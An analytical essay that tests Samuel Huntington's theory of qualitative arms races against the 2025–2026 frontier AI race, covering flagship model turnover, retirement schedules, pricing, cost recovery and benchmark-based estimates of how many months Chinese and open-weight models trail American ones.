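# Model turnover, fast followers and how long leads last in frontier AI

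## Huntington's qualitative race and what AI would have to show

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. A few companies, nearly all in the United States or China, build these models, and each keeps replacing its own with better ones. The company with the best model has a lead, and in a looser sense so does its country. How long a lead lasts matters to governments deciding whether to deny chips to a rival, and to developers deciding how long they can hold a model back for safety work.

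In *Arms Races*, the American political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) argued that when rivals compete by inventing new weapons, whoever gets ahead soon loses the lead and the contest starts again. Much political talk about AI assumes instead that somebody will win and stay the winner, as in President Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

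### Marathons and dashes

Huntington wanted to know when arms races lead to war and when they take its place. He defined an arms race as a progressive, competitive increase in armaments, in peacetime, by two states or coalitions with conflicting purposes or mutual fears. The increase is competitive only if each side sets its own armaments by looking at the other's. A state that buys weapons to relieve unemployment, or because it wants a fixed number of them whatever anyone else does, is not in an arms race.

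A state can gain on its rival by adding more of the existing kinds of weapons, which makes the race quantitative, or by replacing them with new and more effective kinds, which makes it qualitative. France and Germany competed mainly on the number of soldiers between 1871 and 1914. The German army bill of 1880, for example, added 25,000 men and cited military reforms abroad as the reason. Policymakers in a quantitative race have to decide how much to add, while those in a qualitative race have to decide how soon to replace what they have. Most real races contain some of each.

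Huntington compared the quantitative race to a marathon of unknown length, which the side with more resources and determination will probably win. A state that falls well behind is unlikely ever to recover. He compared the qualitative race to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line. Every new weapon starts a new race to develop and accumulate it, and faster invention makes each dash shorter and keeps the two sides closer together. He wrote of qualitative superiority, "Once achieved it is always lost." He was therefore fairly relaxed about the danger of war, though he allowed that a state about to lose its superiority might attack first. The same reasoning also led him to prefer arms agreements that limit numbers but not invention.

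### Why a lead disappears

One reason is that a new weapon devalues the old stock, so the side with the biggest stock loses the most. A state may own most of the world's best wooden battleships, but that advantage is worth very little once a wooden battleship cannot survive a fight. Huntington concluded that innovation usually helps the weaker side, at least for a time, and that the stronger side naturally tends to leave things as they are.

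Another reason is that separate laboratories working on the same problem tend to reach the same answer at about the same time. Before the First World War, the advanced countries drew on a common pool of knowledge, and private arms firms sold to any interested state. Governments later took over much of the research and made it secret. Huntington thought this had changed little, because the major powers were still about equally able to develop what they knew.

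Huntington also argued that slow production would limit a state's lead even if its laboratories developed a new weapon first. A weapon takes several years to go from original design to large numbers in service. During that time, news of it leaks out, and the second state starts its own programme before the first has enough of the weapons to gain a decisive advantage.

The obvious counterexample in 1958 was the atomic bomb, which the United States alone possessed from 1945 to 1949. Huntington replied that this was an accident of timing, because the Americans had developed the bomb in one conflict and carried it over into a rivalry that had barely begun. The pattern he expected soon appeared. The Soviet Union had its atomic bomb four years after the United States, but its hydrogen bomb came only ten months after the American one, and by 1957 the two countries were about even in developing long-range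 missiles.

This evidence is suggestive, but it consists of two lags and a tie, all between the same two states. The atomic bomb is also a poor example of separate laboratories reaching the same answer, because spies had passed American designs to Soviet physicists. Such spillover, in which knowledge passes from one developer to its rivals, also supports Huntington's conclusion that the lead does not last, but for a different reason. The difference matters in practice because a government can try to stop leaks but can do very little about a rival who has the same idea independently.

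### The ironclads

Huntington's most detailed example only partly fits his theory. For nearly a century before the 1840s, the French navy was roughly two-thirds as strong as the British. In 1858 France began building four ironclads, steam warships with iron armour, and it launched the first in November 1859. Britain launched its first ironclad thirteen months later. The Admiralty was still building wooden ships, and in 1861 it made its largest ever request for timber. By May 1861 France had finished or begun fifteen ironclads and Britain seven. In February 1863 each navy had four ready for action, but the French ships carried 146 guns and the British 116.

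The race was over by 1866, when Britain had nineteen ironclads to France's thirteen, and heavier guns. That is nearly 3:2, and the two navies stayed at about that ratio afterwards.

So France's lead vanished, as the theory predicts. But the theory also holds that a qualitative race tends toward equality, and Britain instead regained its earlier position. It had more coal, iron and industry than France, and it used them to build the new kind of ship. Huntington himself wrote that French parity could only be temporary given British resources, and that the long-run effects of an innovation depend on more than the current balance of forces.

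Huntington's general claim holds, if at all, when innovations follow one another quickly. Britain needed about six years from the first French launch to restore the old ratio. Had a further invention made the ironclad obsolete after three, the British yards would have had to start over, with France still in the running. An innovation therefore resets a race, rather than just interrupting one side's superiority, only if the next innovation arrives before the richer side can outbuild the poorer one.

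Richard Jennings, a US Army colonel at the National War College, later checked the argument against the Cold War in *The US/Soviet Arms Competition* (1974). He counted a race as quantitative if both sides' armaments grew by an average of at least 5 percent a year over at least three years. He counted it as qualitative if new kinds of weapon replaced the old about every five years and made the earlier technology obsolete; steady improvement did not qualify. By that standard, he found six revolutionary changes in strategic offensive weapons in 28 years, or one every four to five years. Because the two powers had also reached rough nuclear parity, he gave Huntington qualified support.

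His other findings are harder to reconcile with the hundred-yard dashes. After all six changes the United States still had the qualitative lead it had started with. The Soviet Union had gained ground and reached parity, but it seemed to have made up for part of its deficit in quality with quantity. In 1970 it passed the Americans in the total number of bombers and missiles.

### Models, generations and developers

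An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly adjusting them against a huge body of data. Training a model, testing it and running it for customers all take a great deal of compute, meaning chips and processing time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, specialised labour and computing resources.

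A generation is a round of new models that replaces an older round. The term is less precise than "ironclad". Earlier improvements came mostly from making models larger and using more data and computing power in the initial training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training, which is further training after the initial run, and from letting a model use more computing power while it answers. A new generation can therefore be a wholly new model or a heavily reworked old one.

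Some developers keep their models closed, holding the weights on their own servers and selling access. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone, including rivals, can download and run. American frontier developers have mostly kept their models closed, while China is a major source of open ones.

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, described the frontier at the end of November 2026 as largely a contest among the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building their own models. The Chinese field is much more crowded. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project, Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, and Moonshot AI is a Beijing startup. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei each have their own model families, and in June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan joined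 them with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* picks out DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the open-weight models Chinese companies have released.

### Is it an arms race at all?

There is a respectable case that military competition over AI is not an arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon, and that military competition over it does not meet the traditional definition of an arms race. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) relays another of the sceptics' arguments, that military spending on AI is growing far more slowly than spending does in real arms races. Rendall and colleagues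 worry far more than the sceptics about the dangers of racing, but they also note that nobody can count AI the way one counts planes or missiles.

This seems right as an objection to the label. Huntington's definition limits arms races to states or coalitions, so OpenAI and Anthropic cannot be in one. But his argument about leads rests on obsolescence, parallel discovery and slow production, and none of these requires the technology to be a weapon. One can check whether they hold for AI models.

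How long a lead lasts could easily depend on whether it belongs to a company or a country. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, distinguishes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take turns in front, each company's lead is short but the American lead continues. Gul suggests that China may never have one company that overtakes the Americans on every measure, and that different Chinese companies may instead get ahead at different things.

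Something like this happened in July 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on the 16th. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day K3 had displaced Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced offering, at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding, or building the part of a website that users see. No Chinese model had done that before. This could be a new dash from a new starting line, or just one good result in a single skill. To tell which, one needs to know what would count as Huntington's pattern.

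### Three tests

A new generation of AI models could well devalue the last, since few people will want an old model if a better one is available at a similar price. But a leading developer also has chips, data, skilled staff and customers, and these do not become obsolete when the model does. The ironclad made Britain's wooden fleet obsolete, but Britain's ironworks remained as useful as ever and decided the outcome of the race. If the lasting advantage in AI lies in compute, a new generation could make every existing model worthless and the leader would still keep its lead.

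The value of a lead depends on how long rivals take to catch up compared with how long the leader needs to use it. Ten months was short for the hydrogen bomb because building an arsenal takes years. A trained model is a file, and its developer can run as many copies as its chips allow, so the long gap between design and quantity production that Huntington relied on largely disappears. That ought to make a short lead more useful than it was in 1958. But getting an army or an economy to work differently because of the model may take far longer than ten months. Meanwhile, a fast follower, a developer that reaches a capability soon after the leader and usually at lower cost, can succeed without matching everything the leader has, as long as it arrives before the leader has done something that catching up later cannot undo.

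Huntington's theory looks weakest, on his own evidence and on that of Jennings, on whether a new generation brings a reset in the strict sense, wiping out the old lead so that rivals start level again. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt this. Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, examined how a country's position in a race to develop a new weapon affects the effort it puts in, and found that the leader outspends the laggard and that both try harder when the follower catches up. That analysis concerns positions within one race, but if the same pattern carries over into the next, the old leader starts with more money.

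Unlike a hydrogen bomb, an AI model may help design its successor, a possibility Huntington had no reason to consider. If it helps enough, the result is a compounding lead, which grows because it lets its holder move faster. But a lead can survive a change of generation without compounding. Even if models became outdated within months and rivals matched each one before anyone had gained much from it, the same country could still be ahead at the end, as the United States was after the six changes that Jennings counted.

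## How quickly frontier models are replaced

Huntington thought leads were short partly because new weapons made old ones nearly worthless. Release dates roughly indicate how often this could happen with AI models. The table below lists the successive flagships of five developers from January 2025 to early December 2026. A flagship is a developer's strongest general-purpose model on sale, and the number in brackets is the number of days before the same developer released a better one. The dates for OpenAI and Anthropic come from endoflife.date, a website that tracks when software products are released and retired, and Google's come from its own release notes.

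| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | DeepSeek | Moonshot AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 24 Feb (87) | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 5 Feb (48); Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 Mar (238) | R1, Jan | Kimi K1.5, Jan |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | o3, 16 Apr (113) | Claude Opus 4, 22 May (75) | | | |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | GPT-5, 7 Aug (97) | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 Aug (55); Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep (56) | | V3.1, Aug | Kimi K2, Jul |
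| Oct–Dec 2025 | GPT-5.1, 12 Nov (29); GPT-5.2, 11 Dec (84) | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov (73) | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov (93) | V3.2, Dec | Kimi K2 Thinking, Nov |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4, 5 Mar (49) | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb (70) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb (236) | | Kimi K2.5, Jan |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | GPT-5.5, 23 Apr (77) | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 Apr (42); Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May (12); Claude Fable 5, 9 Jun (84) | | V4, by May | |
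| Jul–Sep 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 Jul (56); GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep (75) | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 Sep (69) | | | Kimi K3, 16 Jul |
| Oct–Dec 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 Nov | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 Nov | Gemini 4 Argon, 13 Oct (28); Gemini 4 Carbon, 10 Nov | | |

The median flagship lasted 76 days at OpenAI, 70 at Anthropic and 93 at Google, though Google's intervals range from 28 to 238 days. The Chinese releases in the table are mostly three to seven months apart. Some entries are debatable. Sonnet 4.5, for example, may not count as a flagship because Anthropic was still selling the larger Opus 4.1 when it released Sonnet 4.5, but leaving it out only raises Anthropic's median to 73 days. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have stopped being Google's best model for some purposes well before October 2026, because Google released four upgrades of its lighter Flash line in the meantime.

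Seventy-odd days is a very short interval between releases, but GPT-5.5 is not obviously a new kind of model compared with GPT-5.4. Jennings did not count steady improvement when he looked for qualitative races in the Cold War. If only whole-number changes count, the interval is about a year: thirteen months from GPT-5 to GPT-6, a little over twelve from Claude 4 to Claude 5, eleven from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4, and twelve from Kimi K2 to K3. Version numbers are partly marketing, and a model with a decimal version number can be a large change from the one before. Even so, a generation a year is four or five times as fast as the turnover Jennings found in strategic weapons.

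A frontier model can be replaced within weeks. Google released Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model on 13 October 2026. Fifteen days later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a stronger model, which went on general sale on 10 November. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google had announced by 1 December that it would withdraw Argon and send all requests for it to Carbon from 15 December, nine weeks after Argon's release.

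### From best model to shutdown

Most models stay on sale much longer than they remain their developer's flagship. Businesses usually reach a model through an API, a connection that lets their own software send it requests, and they need time to adapt when the model disappears. OpenAI gives them at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for 97 days but will stay in the API until 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release. GPT-5.1 was the flagship for only 29 days and will stay until April 2027. Models leave the ChatGPT app sooner. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from the app on 11 March 2026, four months after its launch, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

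Anthropic's models have shorter lives than they used to. Claude 2.0 lasted two years and Claude Opus 3 lasted 22 months, according to endoflife.date, while Opus 4 lasted about 13 months and Opus 4.1 exactly 12. Anthropic has also cut its notice period for retiring models, from at least six months in an autumn 2024 version of its *Model Deprecations* to 60 days in the December 2026 version. It says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, so an old model may disappear while people still want it.

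These schedules can also slip. In December 2025 Google listed June 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the model stayed available until 1 December 2026. Google then began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The flagship of early 2025 was clearly obsolete, since a model from the lighter line had become an adequate substitute.

Usage can collapse well before a model is shut down. *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, accounted for 0.1 percent of daily traffic by January 2026. Some of this drop probably happened because many people use whatever model ChatGPT offers by default. Still, Huntington's point about devalued stock seems to apply fairly well to AI models.

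### The falling price of a fixed ability

The price of a given level of ability also falls quickly, which is another sign of obsolescence. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that the price of equivalent performance falls by a median factor of 50 a year. At that rate, the price halves about every nine weeks and falls to about a seventh in six months.

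This estimate depends on what counts as equivalent. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* also gives the example of Qwen 3.5-35B, a small Alibaba model that matches Claude Sonnet 4.5 on selected benchmarks (standard tests) for 97 percent less per input token. But a small model can match a large one on a few benchmarks and still be worse at many other tasks. For a customer with varied or unusual work, the price of an equivalent model probably falls more slowly than estimated.

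The best model available does not get cheaper in the same way. When an introductory offer ended on 30 November, Google doubled Carbon's price to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. But a developer can charge a premium only while customers lack a good cheaper alternative, and alternatives arrive quickly. *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) noted on the day Carbon went on sale that its introductory price undercut both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Eight days later, Google offered Gemini 4 Neon, which it described as having frontier-level intelligence, at $15 per million output tokens. By then DeepSeek had set a regular price of $3.48 for V4 Pro, according to a comment on *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*. These models are not equally good, so the price differences do not measure how fast prices fall, but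 the cheaper models do limit what the leader can charge.

### Earning back the cost

A developer spends most of the money for a model before selling it, and has to earn that money back from gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of running the model for customers. If the model cost *C* to develop and brings in gross profit *g* each month for *T* months, the developer recovers a fraction *gT/C* of the development cost.

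A model that cost $5 billion and earned $0.5 billion a month would need ten months to break even. If a better model replaced it after six months, it would have earned $3 billion, or 60 percent of its cost. If it lasted two and a half months, roughly the median at OpenAI, it would recover 25 percent.

The calculation assumes that profit stays level until the replacement arrives and then stops, but neither assumption is quite true. If competition reduces monthly profit by 15 percent each month, total earnings would never exceed about $3.3 billion, and the model would never pay for itself. But a model that is no longer the best can still bring in money, and customers who move to its successor usually keep paying the same company.

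Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both suggested that individual models pay for themselves, and that their companies lose money only because they are already paying for bigger successors. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Epoch AI's Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tested this on GPT-5. They defined the model's life as the period from its release on 7 August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it on 11 December. Because OpenAI's finances are known only for the whole company, they counted all of the company's sales in those four months, including older models and ChatGPT subscriptions.

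OpenAI's revenue was an estimated $6 billion, assuming monthly revenue grew exponentially from just over $1 billion in July to about $1.7 billion at the end of the year. Running the models cost about $4 billion, assuming this spending rose in line with revenue. That left a gross profit of about $2 billion, a margin of roughly 30 percent. Salaries, marketing and administration used up almost all of that profit, even before accounting for a deal that gave Microsoft about a fifth of OpenAI's revenue.

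Development cost is harder to estimate because nobody can say exactly which of a company's experiments belong to which model. Sevilla and colleagues counted only what OpenAI spent on research and development in the four months between the releases of o3 and GPT-5, which they estimated at $5 billion. On these figures, GPT-5 had earned back about 40 percent of its development cost when its successor was released. They attribute GPT-5's short life to competition, noting that Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

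The conclusion is less damning than it sounds, because the revenue covers everything OpenAI sold and the cost covers all its research. This is close to comparing the company's gross profit over four months with its research spending over the previous four. A company whose revenue triples every year, as OpenAI's was doing, will look unprofitable on that comparison if its research spending is growing too. Sevilla and colleagues also point out that some of the research behind GPT-5 will help with GPT-6. But their figures count against the claim that models were already earning back their costs, and they show how much replacing models quickly depends on investors willing to cover the shortfall.

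Those investors may have to cover more. In July 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the next generation of frontier models would need "much larger base models" (9to5Google, 2026). If each generation costs more to compete in than the last, frequent new starts do not necessarily help the weaker side.

### What survives a new generation

When a new generation of models comes out, the old weights lose most of their value, and the developer can no longer charge a premium for their use. Customers also lose some of what they have built. When OpenAI shuts down a model, for example, it also shuts down the versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further for their own purposes).

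Most of the rest of the business survives when a model is replaced. The chips, data, and training and testing code used for the old model can be used for the new one, though they age too. Staff stay unless a competitor hires them, and most customers and their revenue stay as well. These assets correspond to Britain's coal, iron and shipyards in the ironclad race.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives some idea of how unequal AI developers' resources are. Developers use most of their compute for experiments, not for the final training run of a released model. What they learn from these experiments, including which ideas failed, is useful for the next model. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earned about twice as much as those at DeepSeek,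 after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China. Epoch AI concluded, on evidence it called limited, that smaller developers probably cannot make up a tenfold disadvantage in compute by being more efficient.

The main reason to doubt that a new generation brings a full reset is that developers have unequal resources. When Anthropic replaces Claude Opus 4.8 with Fable 5, a competitor still has its own chips and staff, which may be a tenth as many or half as good as Anthropic's.

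The best reply is that customers, at least, can leave. If they can switch to a better model in an afternoon, a developer that misses a generation soon loses the revenue that pays for everything else. There is some evidence that switching is this easy. In November 2024 Google made Gemini available through OpenAI's software libraries, so a company whose programs already used OpenAI's models could try Google's without rewriting much. Frequent retirements make switching easier still, because customers who have to test a replacement anyway can include a competitor's model. OpenAI advises customers who are losing a model to run typical requests on the old and new ones and compare quality, speed and cost.

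Switching models still takes work. Even moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, both Google models, requires changing how a program calls outside tools and controls the model's reasoning. Some users also become attached to a particular model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes a passionate campaign to save GPT-4o, although the traffic figures suggest the campaigners were few. Businesses matter more for revenue, and Sevilla and colleagues think their contracts are becoming harder to leave. None of this evidence shows how many customers change supplier when a better model appears.

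Google's record suggests that a developer can miss several rounds of releases and still catch up. Between 19 February and 13 October 2026 it released no new top-end model, while OpenAI and Anthropic released four each. Google still had its search business and its own AI chips, and Pichai said in July that its first priority in allocating those chips was to compete at the frontier. In late October it announced Carbon, which had what Franzen called "then-industry leading benchmarks". Anthropic released Fable 5.2 twelve days later.

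## Measuring a lead in months

Release dates show that Google went almost eight months without a new top-end model in 2026, but not how far behind it fell. Measuring that requires testing the models and converting their scores into time. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single number for each model. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, has its own scale.

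### What the points mean

CAISI (2026) adapts its method from item response theory, which psychologists use to work out how able students are and how hard their exam questions are. Every model has an ability θ, every task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. Nobody can observe either number directly, so CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a large table of which models solved which tasks. The fit assigns high difficulty to tasks that only strong models solve and high ability to models that solve hard tasks.

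The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. In this statistical model they equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the AI model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two AI models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI scales ability so that a 400-point difference means ten times the odds.

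CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and V4 Pro at 800, each give or take 28. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). The ratio applies to odds, not to the number of tasks solved. If V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about 93 percent, and if V4 Pro has 10 percent, GPT-5.5 should have about 61 percent. On a task that V4 Pro nearly always solves, the two models' chances should be almost equal.

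A factor of fourteen still looks high next to the raw results. On PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a software tool in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 Pro 44 percent, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only four or five times as high. Part of the explanation is that a benchmark includes some tasks that both models solve and some that neither does, and these dilute the difference. Another part may be the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability at everything. V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.5 on one set of competition mathematics problems, at 96 percent, but solved less than half as many hacking challenges. The overall score therefore depends on how much each subject counts, and CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

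### From points to months

CAISI converts points to months by finding when the best American models had the follower's score. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. The 460 points are the capability gap, the difference in measured ability at one moment. The eight months are the calendar lag, the time since the leader had the follower's current score. A third measure, the catch-up time, is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped improving. It depends on how fast the follower is improving.

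When progress speeds up, a lead can stay the same in months but grow in capability. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 14 ECI points a year after OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. At that pace, a follower seven months behind is about 8 points behind. The top score then rose from 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, according to ProPakistani and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). At this faster pace of about 26 points a year, a follower seven months behind is 15 points behind. If it kept improving by 14 points a year, it would need about 13 months to reach the leader's current score. The blogger thezvi makes the same point in *On Kimi K3*, calling the months "denser now".

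### Four to eight months, mostly

Epoch AI has used the ECI to compare Chinese models with American ones since 2023. It has separately compared open-weight models with the best closed ones, most recently in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). The two comparisons overlap because most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models are American.

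CAISI used much the same method in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) as in its earlier DeepSeek evaluation. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined only hacking ability. It tested models on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, and in simulated computer networks, where they had to carry out a long attack step by step. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes two later results, one on reasoning about furniture assembly and one on hacking.

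| Tester | Published | Follower | Tests | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Oct 2025 | Best open-weight models | ECI | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Data to Dec 2025 | Best Chinese models since 2023 | ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects, some tests held out | 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average |
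| CAISI | Jul 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months (level with GPT-5.2) |
| CAISI | Jul 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months (level with Opus 4.6) |
| AISI | Jul 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Sep 2026 | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Oct 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

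AISI had measured a longer hacking lag, of 6 to 10 months, for open-weight models from January to September 2025. Epoch AI used a different set of tests for its October 2026 figure, so that figure does not show that the lag has started growing again.

### Why the figures differ

Estimates differ most for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, it was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI, as noted, estimated the lag at eight months. A developer can train its model towards public tests, either deliberately or by accident if the questions turn up in the training data, but it cannot easily do this with held-out tests, whose questions are not public. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 79. On PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, the scores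 were 44 and 60. The gap was similar on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that its owners show to few outsiders, where the scores were 46 and 63.

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. But on PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below the older Opus 4.6.

Secrecy is probably not the whole explanation, since V4 Pro also did badly on CAISI's hacking challenges, which are public. A company can also choose to report the subjects its model is good at. CAISI is part of the US government, so it isn't neutral either, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science benchmark to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI's figure seems the better guide to general ability.

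The measured lead can depend on the subject tested, even when one organisation does all the testing. In late 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, then the strongest Chinese model. It scored 93 percent on problems from a Stanford mathematics contest, slightly more than GPT-5, which was three months older. On SWE-Bench Verified it scored 56 percent, while Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, scored 67 percent. It was therefore level with the frontier in one subject and more than five months behind in another. The length of the task can also affect the result. AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable on short hacking tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the hacking frontier. AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

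Some of the disagreement between Epoch AI's four months and CAISI's eight may arise because the frontier moves unevenly. The top ECI score barely changed between August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 150, and November, when Gemini 3 Pro reached 153. Epoch AI gives Z.ai's GLM-5.1 practically the same score as GPT-5, 149.9, and it was released eight months after GPT-5. Thirteen days later Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. The first American model to beat that score was Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old, so an improvement of less than two points cut the lag from eight months to five.

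Epoch AI's error range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which is much wider than two points. Neighbouring models' scores are probably off in the same direction, so their order is more certain than the range suggests, but a difference of a month or two between published lags may still mean nothing.

### Models nobody can buy yet

Nearly all these lags run from one release date to another, but developers finish their models before releasing them. If the leader holds a finished model for *h* months before release and the follower holds one for *k* months, the development lag is the release lag plus *h* − *k*. A follower that releases each model as soon as it is finished would look closer than it is if the leader holds its models back.

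The delay can last months. Epoch AI lists o3 as first published on 20 December 2024, but OpenAI did not put it on sale until 16 April 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, selected partners were already using it to find security flaws, before any public release. In CAISI's testing, Mythos Preview scored 80 percent on PortBench, compared with 61 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released to the public in late May. Comparing GLM-5.2 only with the Anthropic models on sale that spring would have missed about half of Anthropic's advantage on that test. Chinese developers may also have better models they have not released, so correcting for the delay may not always favour the Americans, though companies that give their weights away have less reason to wait.

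### Gaps that have not closed

A calendar lag is also backward-looking, because it measures how long ago the leader reached the level that the follower has now matched. A government or company worried about today's best model wants to know how long rivals will take to match that model. The two periods are equal only if the follower keeps pace with the leader.

AISI's hacking results show how they might differ. The models it matched with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its figure of 4 to 7 months might not predict how long open-weight models would take to repeat those jumps. By October, about six months later, they still had not quite done so. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on the hacking version of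 the ECI, above GPT-5.4's 157 but below GPT-5.5's 162 and Mythos Preview's 165. The best closed models had by then reached 171. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that briefly topped a coding leaderboard in July, reached step 17 of AISI's 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

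In late November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on copying. This is a forecast, so it does not conflict with a measured lag of six or seven months.

### Who led when

No Chinese developer has taken the lead on the ECI, which should have happened at least occasionally if each new generation wiped out the old lead. Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.2, which all set records in 2026, are American too.

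The best test of a reset is probably the arrival of reasoning models, because they were a new kind of model and not just an improved one. They brought China close to the United States but not level with it, and the gap then widened. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and R1 scored about 139 when OpenAI's o1 led with about 143. By late April 2026, the best Chinese score in Epoch AI's data was nearly 8 points below the best American one.

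The lead has changed hands often among American developers. GPT-4 was the top model for about a year from March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no later model had held that position for a third as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top spot changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus took it from GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model stayed there for about seven weeks.

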